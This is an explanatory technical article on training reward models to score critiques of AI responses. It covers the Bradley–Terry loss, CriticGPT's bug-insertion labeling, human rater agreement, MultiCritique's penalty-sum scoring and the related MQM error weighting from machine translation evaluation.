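# Training Reward Models on Pairs of Critiques Instead of Pairs of Responses

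## What does it mean to train a reward model on critiques?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a number, the reward, which estimates how good people would judge the text to be. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use reward models during training. The language model generates text, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The text is usually a response to a user's request, but it can also be a critique, which points out flaws in a response and often suggests repairs.

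A reward model for critiques scores the critique, and the quality of the response being critiqued should not affect the score. An accurate critique of a terrible essay should therefore score higher than a careless critique of an excellent one. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained such a reward model on human ratings of critiques and used it to build CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, did not use human ratings. Their system, MultiCritique, is the fullest published example of the method.

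### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Absolute grades from human raters are noisy, since one person may give a 5 out of 7 where another gives a 3. McAleese and colleagues note that ratings are more consistent within a side-by-side comparison. Most reward models therefore learn from preference pairs, each made up of two texts written for the same input, one labeled chosen and the other rejected.

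To learn from these labels, the reward model needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, starts from the assumption that every item i has a hidden positive strength p_i, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability

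P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A network's output can be negative, so the strength becomes an exponential of the reward: p_i = e^(r_i). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = sigmoid(r_i − r_j).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself. If both critiques in every pair review the same response, the training data also contain no direct information on whether a good critique of one response should score above a good critique of another.

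Training looks for the network that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For one pair, this means minimising the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the network gives the chosen text a reward of 1.5 and the rejected text 0.5. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the human choice is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the network assigned the two rewards the other way round, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The push to widen the difference equals one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, and training works hardest on the pairs that the network has in the wrong order. The label records only which text is better. Whether the loss should also take account of how much better is a separate matter, which involves a number called a loss margin.

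According to Lambert, developers add a small linear layer to an existing language model to convert the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. They run the model on both texts in each pair, compute the loss and adjust the weights, commonly going through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

The texts in the formula don't have to be responses. In a response reward model, the shared input is the user's request, and the two texts are responses to it. In a critique reward model, the shared input is the request and one response, and the two texts are critiques of that response. Lan and colleagues train theirs with a variant called focal ranking loss, which gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly and confidently.

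### What a critic is for

A critic is a language model that writes critiques. CriticGPT, for example, takes a question and an answer and writes comments on quoted passages of the answer. In one case from McAleese and colleagues, the task is to write a Python function that opens files only if they are inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's answer checks whether the file's path starts with /safedir. CriticGPT writes that this check is insecure, because a symbolic link or a directory with a similar name, such as /safedir-old, would get past it, and recommends a safer function.

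OpenAI wanted such comments because the people who rate responses miss problems. The contractors in the study had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the bugs that other contractors had planted than the model did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable because the 24% covers only answers the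 critic had flagged, though flagging suspicious answers is part of a critic's purpose.

The model that wrote a response can also use a critique to revise it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, built a critic called CTRL for this purpose and tested it on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88% of the problems unaided, 11.76% after one round of critique and revision with CTRL, and 15.15% after three rounds.

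Critiques are also useful in automatic evaluation, where a model replaces the human rater. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, calls a model that writes its assessment in words a generative reward model. A written assessment gives more information than a score alone, and a person can check it.

Critics also make errors. They can raise false alarms by criticising sound content, or make omissions by failing to mention real flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that models invented bugs and complained about trifles at a much higher rate than people did. Training CriticGPT reduced this rate, but not to the human level. When a model uses critiques to revise its work, a false alarm can be worse than no criticism, because it may lead the model to break something that worked.

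### Why imitating good critiques falls short

The simplest way to train a critic is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect critiques from a strong model such as GPT-4 and train a smaller model to reproduce them word by word. Lan and colleagues object that GPT-4's critiques contain errors and that the smaller model inherits them. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in an example, so the smaller model learns to copy false alarms as well as correct remarks. It also gets no examples of what to avoid. Xi, Huang and colleagues note in *Critique-RL* that existing approaches typically need a stronger model or other supervisor to supply the critiques. This is a problem for a developer who wants to improve the strongest critic available, because there is no stronger one to copy.

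Xie and colleagues tested how much a critic improves through imitation alone. They had the model write critiques using hints from test results, such as the exact error message of a failing program, then removed the hints and fine-tuned the model on the critiques. The resulting critic was better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, here averaged over passing and failing programs) rose from 61.19 to 68.55. But its advice was no more useful than before, since the pass rate after one revision was 8.36%, exactly what the untrained model achieved by critiquing itself. The fine-tuned critic's advice repaired 3.52% of all programs and broke 3.03%. After further training with a reward, the critic's advice repaired 4.73% and broke only 0.85%, which raised the pass rate to 11.76%.

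*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the order of training. Its model first learns to comment on its own reasoning after every step by imitating critiques from a strong model such as GPT-5. It is then trained with rewards, because imitation is "limited by data coverage and generalization".

CTRL's reward came from running the revised program against its tests, so the experiment supports rewarding critiques but doesn't show how well a learned reward would work. Most requests come without tests, and some outputs, such as essays and travel advice, can't be run at all. McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for such open-ended tasks. A critique reward model can provide a reward without tests because it learns from ranked critiques to estimate how good a new critique is.

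Reinforcement learning then uses the estimate to train the critic. The critic writes critiques of many responses, the reward model scores each critique, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring critiques more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Both CriticGPT and MultiCritique use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the model.

How much this adds depends on how good the imitation stage was. Lan and colleagues built their imitation data by merging critiques from four models and discarding the parts that GPT-4 judged to be wrong. In their experiments, most of the improvement came from imitating these critiques. On CriticBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, imitation raised the F1 score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 24.71 to 75.15, and reinforcement learning with the critique reward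 model raised it only to 75.66. The gain from reinforcement learning was clearer in the quality of the written critiques, which GPT-4 rated on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 3.73 to 5.71 with imitation and to 6.07 with reinforcement learning. For mathematics and coding questions, the share of correct revisions did not improve with reinforcement learning (19.33% before, 19.26% after).

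### Three ways to use a critique in reward modelling

Several different methods combine critiques with reward models, and their descriptions sound alike, so an example helps to distinguish them. A user asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 10:00 and covers 150 km at 60 km/h. The response divides 150 by 60 to get 2.5 hours, but misreads this as 2 hours 50 minutes and gives the arrival time as 12:50. Critique A corrects the travel time to 2 hours 30 minutes and the arrival time to 12:30. Critique B contains a false alarm, the claim that the division should give 2.4, and omits the real flaw.

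**(a) The critique is the item compared.** The reward model takes in the request, the response and one critique, and outputs a reward for the critique. Each pair has the same request and response, with critique A chosen and critique B rejected, so the model can lower its loss only by picking up differences between the critiques. The following sections are about this use, and the other two serve as contrasts. The two main examples differ in how they decide which critique is better. For CriticGPT, contractors rated several critiques of the same code. For MultiCritique, GPT-4 classified the errors in each critique, and a sum of penalties for those errors determined the ranking. In practice, this kind of training need not be fully separate from ordinary reward modelling. CriticGPT's reward model learned from all of the team's critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's training data as the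 computing budget allowed.

**(b) The critique is extra input.** Here the reward is for the response. Suppose a second response gives the correct time, 12:30. The preference pair then consists of the correct response (chosen) and the 12:50 response (rejected), and the reward model receives a critique alongside each response before scoring it. Critique A would help it give the faulty response a low reward. Critique B might mislead it, but training does not mark critique B as worse than another critique, because the pair compares only responses. Wu describes a related design, the semi-scalar reward model, which produces both a written critique and a numerical score, usually from two separate output layers. Whether the added critique makes the score more accurate is an empirical question about response reward models.

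**(c) The critiques determine which response is preferred.** A critic reviews both responses, and the flaws it lists determine the label. Critique A reports a serious error in the response with 12:50, while a critique of the correct response reports only a skipped step in the working, so the correct response is preferred. The critiques can then be discarded, since a reward model trained on the pair needs only the request and the responses. The use of CriticGPT to recheck the "flawless" answers was close to this, because a critique led a person to lower a response's rating.

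Under (c), a bad critique can still produce the right label. Critique B also reports a serious error in the response with 12:50, and although that error is imaginary, the label still favors the correct response. A generative reward model that wrote critique B and then picked the right response would receive full reward in any training scheme that checks only the final choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this weakness by supervising both the critique and the verdict that depends on it. High-quality human critiques are expensive to collect, so *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a component called the Meta-Critic to apply criteria drawn from a limited supply of them to data in which only the final preference is known. It also rewards both the critique and the verdict. Both methods therefore have to judge critiques, as (a) does, but they do so to get better verdicts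 on responses.

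## How do people compare two critiques?

Suppose one critique of a buggy program correctly describes a serious bug but also reports a bug that doesn't exist, while another makes only two minor complaints, both justified. The first is arguably more useful, but it contains a false claim. Anyone who labels critique pairs has to settle many cases like this one, which McAleese and colleagues raise in the CriticGPT paper. People did this work before researchers began to automate it by adding up each critique's errors. The two best-documented human labeling efforts, both at OpenAI, date from 2022 and 2024, so they involved much weaker critics than today's.

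### Rating critiques one at a time

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to critique the summaries. They showed contractors a passage, a model's summary and between 8 and 16 model-written critiques of it. Contractors answered yes or no to whether each critique was valid and helpful. The team collected 41,724 of these labels for training and 5,096 for testing, and trained the model to predict them. They scored each critique's helpfulness by dividing the probability the model gave to "yes" by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

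This score was already a kind of reward for critiques, although it didn't come from pairs. The team sampled several critiques of a summary, kept the one with the highest score and had the model use it to rewrite the summary. These rewrites seemed better than rewrites made without a critique, though the results were noisy.

A yes-or-no label doesn't show which of two helpful critiques is better. The contractors also ranked the helpful critiques, but the team never used the rankings for training. Two people comparing critiques agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than two people comparing summaries. This casts some doubt on the project's main assumption, that critiques are easier to judge than the work they are about. Agreement is only a rough substitute for accuracy, but summaries have no answer key to measure accuracy against. Saunders and colleagues also warn that a misleading critique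 of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

To get around this, they had contractors write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. The team could then check whether other people found that flaw. People found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with model-written critiques. The CriticGPT team used the same method to produce training data.

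### Inserting bugs on purpose

McAleese and colleagues give several reasons for not collecting only critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers. Many answers have no severe flaws, so critiques of them are of little use for training a critic. Raters may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may not notice that a critique omits something important. Style can also sway them. Knowing about a bug in advance helps raters most with omissions, because they know what a good critique should mention. It helps less with false alarms, because nobody has checked that the rest of the program is correct.

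The contractors inserted a subtle bug into Python code that ChatGPT had written. In the paper's illustration, a function returns n separate empty lists with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`, which produces n references to a single list, so editing one edits them all. The contractor then describes the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review.

To keep the bugs difficult, contractors ran a critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The team updated the critic twice during the months of data collection, and many of the bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

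The same contractor then saw four critiques of the altered code side by side, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that a person who has just inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique caught it. The drawback was that contractors typically rated their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally admitted that a model had done better.

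For each critique, they filled in a form with these questions:

| Attribute | Question | Rating of 1 | Rating of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known bug | Does it point out the inserted bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Comprehensiveness | Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | Misses problems | Mentions them all |
| Nitpicks | Does it make at least one trivial complaint? | No | Yes |
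| Invented problems | Does it report at least one problem that isn't real? | No | Yes |
| Conciseness | How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| Overall quality | How good is it compared with the others? | Worst | Best |

On the first four questions, a 4 means "I'm unsure". The ratings for nitpicks and invented problems therefore measure how confident the rater is that the critique contains at least one, so a critique with one invented bug can get the same 7 as a critique with five. The contractors also explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced colleagues reviewed a random sample of the tasks.

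### From ratings to rewards

The team compared ratings only within a set of four critiques, because some raters grade more strictly than others. If critique A gets a 6 for overall quality and critique B gets a 3, A is preferred. Each set of four yields up to six pairs.

The reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, so the other attributes influenced it only by affecting those rankings. Contractors were told to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but they decided how to weigh these qualities when they conflicted.

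McAleese and colleagues report the size of their training data in tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Dividing the totals by the average lengths gives about 7,300 altered programs, 5,700 unaltered ones, and 45,000 model-written critiques. At six pairs per program, there are at most 78,000 pairs, and fewer after ties are removed. By these figures, altered programs make up 56% of the data, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that they supplied the "large majority".

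The team used the reward model for reinforcement learning and to search for better critiques when running CriticGPT. They also used it to choose which "flawless" ChatGPT answers to recheck. When they started with the answers whose critiques had the highest rewards, they found more real problems and fewer invented ones. The rewards were evidently somewhat comparable across answers, even though each training pair concerned a single answer.

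To compare critics with each other, McAleese and colleagues turned the preferences into Elo scores, familiar from chess. The probability that a rater prefers critic A's work to critic B's is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the critics' scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units: a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time, as mentioned earlier, on code with naturally occurring bugs. The lead is probably smaller on natural bugs because a person had already caught every one of them, whereas the inserted bugs were harder to spot and closer to what CriticGPT had trained on. On natural bugs, raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, and critiques by people working with CriticGPT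 to those by people working alone 60.4% of the time. The paper's error ranges are 69% confidence intervals (60.5% to 65.1% for CriticGPT against people). 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but would still exclude 50%.

The critiques people prefer don't necessarily help them judge code. In a separate experiment, the team gave contractors 20 minutes to work out which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed its tests. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic, because the team had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique of each solution.

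### How often do raters agree?

McAleese and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much raters agreed on the separate attributes. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It was much higher for the question about the known bug than for comprehensiveness, nitpicks or invented problems. The paper shows these values in bar charts, without exact numbers.

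The team also checked how often two raters preferred the same critique in a pair. Agreement was low on ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code, where raters had no bug description to refer to, and significantly higher on code with inserted bugs. The method breaks ties at random, which pulls measured agreement toward 50%, so raters may have contradicted each other less often than the charts suggest.

Low agreement seems to have made the critics worse. When McAleese and colleagues trained only on comparisons from unaltered code, the critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs in automatic evaluations by GPT-4. They suspect that inconsistent labels weakened the reward model. But leaving out the altered programs also removed many examples of severe bugs, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

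More recent evidence on agreement comes mostly from scientific peer review, where the critiques are reviews of research papers. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) analysed 24,638 ratings of reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference. Leaving out ties, two people who rated the same two reviews put them in opposite orders about 30% of the time. Random ratings would give 50%. People who review papers disagree at a similar rate, so here too, people judged critiques no more consistently than they judged the work. The figure is also close to the 25% disagreement in Saunders and colleagues' study, though the tasks have little in common.

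Agreement looks better when people only have to tell good reviews from bad ones. In *TADDLE* (2026), two annotators scored 90 reviews on a five-point scale. Their scores differed by at most one point on 96.7% of the reviews, and they agreed on whether a review was low quality (1 to 3) or high quality (4 or 5) on 84.4%. A one-point difference can still reverse the order of two similar reviews.

Agreement also depends on the kind of complaint. *CLAIMCHECK* (2025) had five annotators classify the weaknesses that reviewers had raised. Agreement (alpha) was 0.78 for complaints about novelty, 0.52 for related work, 0.45 for insufficient evidence, and lower for the remaining categories. The pilot covered only five reviews, so the exact values don't mean much, but they fit the pattern in the CriticGPT data that some questions about a critique are far easier to agree on than others.

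### Missed bugs against invented ones

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the bug that matters, but also more likely to include a false alarm. The CriticGPT team built its search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, to control this trade-off without retraining the critic.

The search forces the critic to begin quoting a passage of the code, so that it has to find something to comment on. It works as follows:

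1. The critic writes four versions of its first comment, and the reward model picks the best two.
2. The critic continues each of these in four different ways, again starting with a forced quotation. The reward model picks the best two of the eight results.
3. After two more rounds like this, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques, including the shorter ones from earlier rounds. The search returns the candidate with the highest value of

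reward + c × (number of quoted passages),

where c is a number that the developer chooses.

Suppose critique X quotes two passages and has a reward of 1.2, while critique Y quotes five and has a reward of 0.6. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters should prefer X about 65% of the time. If we add a bonus c to the reward for each quoted passage, X scores higher when c is 0.1, by 1.4 to 1.1. Raising c to 0.3 puts Y ahead by 2.1 to 1.8, even though the reward model and the critiques haven't changed.

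McAleese and colleagues tried four search settings, which averaged two, three, four and five quoted passages per critique. Longer lists were more comprehensive but contained more nitpicks and invented problems. The standard version of CriticGPT uses the setting that averaged four. Without the search, CriticGPT's complaints were more often right, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. It had also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

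A single "better critique" label therefore depends on how the raters weigh omissions against false alarms, which they never state. The best balance depends on the use, since false alarms do more harm to a model that revises its code automatically than to a programmer who can dismiss them. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would most help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. To find out, they would have to collect new ratings and train a new model for every setting, which they considered too expensive. The number c is also crude, because it gives the same bonus for a security hole as for a badly named variable.

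Raters also differ in how much weight they give each criterion. In the NeurIPS study, people scored each review on understanding, coverage, supporting evidence and constructiveness, and then gave it an overall score out of 7. Goldberg and colleagues looked for the single rule that best predicted the overall score from the other four. Its predictions were off by about 0.45 points on average, partly because of these differences in weighting, though qualities outside the four criteria may also have contributed.

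One alternative is to keep the judgments separate. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant the correct ones were, and then whether those with at least some significance had sufficient evidence. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported, a pattern that a single label for each review would have hidden.

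### What people do well and badly

People can notice what a critique leaves out if they know the response well enough. The inserted bugs were a way to give raters some of that knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that one human reviewer typically raised only about a quarter of the points that another raised about the same paper, so a rater who relies on their own reading will miss many omissions.

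Seeing two critiques can also help people find the right answer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. On high-school mathematics, participants who worked alone got 66% right. Those who saw two other people's solutions got 83%, and those who also saw two critiques of the solutions got 91%, in about the same time. Because this last group had four other people's work to draw on, a fairer comparison is with a majority vote among five people working alone, which got 82%. Across the five subjects, the group that saw critiques beat such a vote by 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points, and with 64 questions per subject, 1.6 points is one question. Participants were also trying to choose the right answer, which is not quite the same as choosing the better critique.

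Obscure claims are harder for people to judge. In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT flags a short encryption program for importing a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and for discarding a tag needed to detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments is a hallucination, but few readers could tell which without knowing Python's encryption libraries. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about a hallucinated problem.

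Length misleads people too. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755, for instance by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 people to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Of the individual criteria, padding raised coverage scores the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, even though it covered nothing new. If raters of critiques make the same mistake, a reward model will learn it from them, and the critic will learn to pad. The CriticGPT team's instruction to favor concise critiques should work against this.

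Raters who have a stake in the response may also be biased. In the NeurIPS study, authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than comparable reviews that recommended rejecting it.

Human comparison is also slow. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on their ratings, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism, and each had to specialize in the paper's subfield.

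## How are a critique's errors added into one score?

For MultiCritique, Lan and colleagues replaced human raters with GPT-4 and a fixed list of penalties. GPT-4 checks each critique piece by piece, and the penalties for the errors it finds add up to the critique's accumulated severity score. A higher score means a worse critique. Because the penalties are fixed, anyone can look up how much each error counts and see what doesn't count.

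### Four critics and their units

The data come from 10,700 user requests covering 123 kinds of task, from writing code to telling jokes. Eleven language models answered the requests. For most tasks, a response reward model then sorted the answers by quality, and the team kept a poor, a middling and a good one for each request. Reward models are unreliable on mathematics and code, so for those tasks the team took good answers from GPT-4o and poor ones from smaller models. This gave the team about 32,100 responses to critique.

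To make the critics' job easier, GPT-4 first describes what the user wants and lists up to 15 criteria tailored to the request. For requests other than mathematics and code, it also writes a reference response that meets the criteria. The team numbers the sentences of the response being critiqued, or the lines if it is a program, so that critics can refer to them.

GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat then critique the response separately. Lan and colleagues considered letting the models discuss it, but found in a preliminary study that models easily adopt each other's opinions, including wrong ones. The four critiques could then reflect the views of only one or two models. Discussion would also have been slower and more expensive.

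Each critique is a list of critique units, each about one alleged flaw. A unit gives the flaw's location, a description, the criterion the response fails to meet, a severity (negligible, minor, moderate or severe) and a suggested repair. In one example, a user asks the model to play a Viking, and it answers as Bjorn Ironside. The location in one unit is the sentence about Bjorn's father and Bjorn's courage. The description is that the sentence lacks historical depth, the criterion is "information richness", the severity is moderate, and the suggested repair is to describe a battle or prophecy that shaped him.

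The critics averaged between 3.4 (Claude) and 4.0 (GPT-4) units per critique. At that rate, four critiques of every response contain nearly half a million units. Checking units separately gives more detail than the CriticGPT form, which didn't include an error count.

### Seven categories and their penalties

GPT-4 next reads all four critiques of a response together and puts every unit into one of seven categories. Reading them together helps because a correct remark in one critique can expose a mistake in another. Human annotators defined the categories and set a penalty for each:

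| Category | Problem with the unit | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | None | 0 |
| False alarm | The content it criticises is sound | 5 |
| Wrong description | Its account of the flaw is inaccurate or unreasonable | 4 |
| Wrong suggestion | Its repair is unreasonable or would introduce an error | 4 |
| Wrong criterion | It files the flaw under the wrong criterion, or one that doesn't exist | 2 |
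| Wrong severity | It rates the flaw as too serious or not serious enough | 1 |
| Unhelpful suggestion | Its repair is reasonable but wouldn't necessarily improve the response | 1 |

If a critique C has units u_1 to u_n, and w(u) is the penalty for the category of unit u, the score is

S(C) = w(u_1) + w(u_2) + … + w(u_n).

Lan and colleagues call a false alarm a "False Negative ACU", where ACU stands for analytical critique unit. They define it as criticism of content that is "free from any flaws and should not be critiqued". The label is confusing because a false negative is normally a missed flaw, and a false alarm is a false positive. The score penalizes false alarms most heavily and doesn't penalize missed flaws, so a reader who relied on the label alone would get the penalties backwards.

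The line between a false alarm and a wrong criterion is less clear. GPT-4's instructions define a false alarm as a unit whose cited sentence has no flaw *under the criterion that the unit names*. Suppose a response gives a wrong date, and a unit labels this a flaw of style. The sentence has no flaw of style, so the unit fits the definition of a false alarm, which carries a penalty of 5. But the unit also lists a real flaw under the wrong criterion, which carries a penalty of 2. GPT-4 has to choose between them because each unit gets only one category. For the same reason, a unit with both a wrong description and a wrong suggestion gets a penalty of 4 rather than 8.

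### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a short account of the first Moon landing, and a model writes: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on the surface. The crew splashed down in the Atlantic." The response has two flaws. Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon with Armstrong while Collins stayed in orbit, and the crew came down in the Pacific. Three critiques of it might score as follows:

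| Critique | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | No comment | Replaces Collins with Aldrin (0) | Corrects the ocean but calls the mistake severe (1) | 1 |
| B | Claims the year was 1968 (5) | Claims Collins was not on the mission (4) | Notices the wrong ocean but only suggests checking a source (1) | 10 |
| C | Claims the year was 1968 (5) | Replaces Collins with Aldrin but calls the mistake negligible (1) | No comment | 6 |

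A is the best critique, followed by C and then B. A beats C under any positive penalties, because both have a wrong severity and C also has a false alarm. The order of B and C depends on the penalties. Both contain the same false alarm, so C ranks higher only because B's wrong description and unhelpful suggestion together carry a larger penalty than C's wrong severity. C ranks above B even though it misses the wrong ocean, which B identifies.

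According to the 2024 preprint by Lan and colleagues, the critique they merge from the sound units for imitation also enters the ranking, as a fifth critique with a score of 0. The published version leaves this out. They assign the 0 by rule, since GPT-4 doesn't check the merged critique unit by unit as it does the others. Its merging instructions even let it rewrite and include faulty units, or keep a unit whose suggestion is unhelpful. A single critic would lose 1 point for an unhelpful suggestion, but the merged critique loses none, and a rewritten unit could contain a new error.

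The merged critiques average 4.08 units, barely more than the 4.02 in GPT-4's own critiques. Either the four critics mostly reported the same flaws, or GPT-4 discarded many of their units.

These totals determine which critiques become training pairs, because Lan and colleagues require a gap of more than 5.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers who evaluate machine translation were adding up weighted errors well before anyone did so for critiques. European research projects developed the best-known scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), between 2012 and 2018. Annotators mark every error in a translation with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score.

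*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google, 2021) applied MQM to ten translations each of English and Chinese news texts. The team gave 0.1 points to a trivial punctuation error, 1 to any other minor error, 5 to a major error and 25 to a passage too garbled to analyse. The MQM guidelines recommended 10 for a major error, but the team tried weights from 1 to 10 and resampled the data to see how much the ranking of the translation systems changed. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing the systems from one another.

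Other papers use different weights. *adaptMLLM* (2024) keeps the recommended 10 for major errors. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compares several sets of weights in a similar way and finds that 1 for minor, 5 for major and 10 for critical errors gives the most stable ranking. Lan and colleagues report no such test of their seven penalties, so it isn't known how many critique pairs would be ranked the other way round if the penalty for a wrong description were, say, 2 instead of 4.

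Freitag and colleagues seemed to get better rankings of English-to-German translations by having raters mark errors using MQM. The official ratings had placed one of three human translations last out of ten, while the MQM ratings placed all three at the top. However, the MQM raters were professional translators, and other professionals who simply rated each sentence from 0 to 6 also placed the human translations at the top. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better raters rather than from counting errors.

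MultiCritique's closest forerunner in translation evaluation is AutoMQM, which *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) introduces. A language model lists the errors in a translation, and the fixed MQM weights turn the list into a score. MultiCritique scores critiques in much the same way, but unlike MQM, it doesn't mark omissions. Translation annotators can find omissions by comparing the translation with the original text, and the instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), for example, give them a "missing" tag. A critique has no original to compare it with.

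### What the sum ignores

Because MultiCritique has no penalty for omissions, an empty critique scores 0. That is the right score for a perfect response, but for the Moon response it ranks an empty critique above critique A, which found both flaws and only overstated one. If one of the four critics had written nothing, its critique would even qualify as the chosen one in a pair with critique B. Empty critiques were probably rare, given the averages above, but the scoring also favors any critique that raises fewer points to avoid mistakes. Omissions can affect the result only in the later revision check, which compares rewrites based on the two critiques.

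Longer critiques also have more chances to lose points. Suppose that one in five of a critic's units is a false alarm and the rest are correct, so that the expected penalty is 1 point per unit. A critique with three units then has an expected total penalty of 3, and one with ten units has an expected total of 10, even though the longer one contains about eight correct units instead of two or three. Correct units earn no points to offset the penalties, so a critic trained on these totals could learn to say less.

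A critic can still pad its critique without losing points by repeating a correct remark, because GPT-4 is instructed not to mark a unit down for repeating an earlier one. The reason is presumably that the four critics often report the same flaw. However, each repetition of a false alarm subtracts another 5 points.

Translation researchers adjust error scores for length. *LQM* (2026) divides the summed penalties by the number of words in the translation, and *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports penalty points per 100 words. This works because the original text largely determines the translation's length. A critique's length is up to the critic, which could lower its average penalty by adding trivial but correct remarks. If MultiCritique divided by the number of units, critique C would score 3, but adding six such remarks would reduce its score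 to 0.75.

Adding up errors can also give very different critiques the same score. Five wrong severities count as much as one false alarm, though a model revising its answer could safely ignore all five. A false alarm about a comma counts as much as one that leads a programmer to delete a security check. Every unit already includes a severity rating, so a developer could increase the penalty for false alarms about supposedly severe flaws, but Lan and colleagues use a fixed penalty of 5.

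### Capping the sum

A cap would keep long lists of errors from dominating the score. Freitag and colleagues told annotators to mark at most the five worst errors in each segment, which kept scores between 0 and 25. A method from July 2026 uses a much tighter cap, but it adds up the flaws of responses instead of the errors of critiques.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, wanted to pick out clearly good and clearly bad responses from 54,236 that the model Mistral-7B had written. Three copies of another model, Qwen3-8B, rate each response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy acts as a critic and lists the response's flaws. A minor flaw costs 0.05, a moderate one 0.10 and a severe one 0.15, and the method subtracts the total from all three ratings:

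adjusted rating = rating − min(sum of penalties, 0.15).

One severe flaw or three minor ones reach the cap on deductions, and further flaws don't lower the rating any further. A response counts as good only if all three adjusted ratings are at least 7 and don't differ too much. The deduction is so small that it matters only at the boundary, where a 7 with one minor flaw becomes 6.95 and fails.

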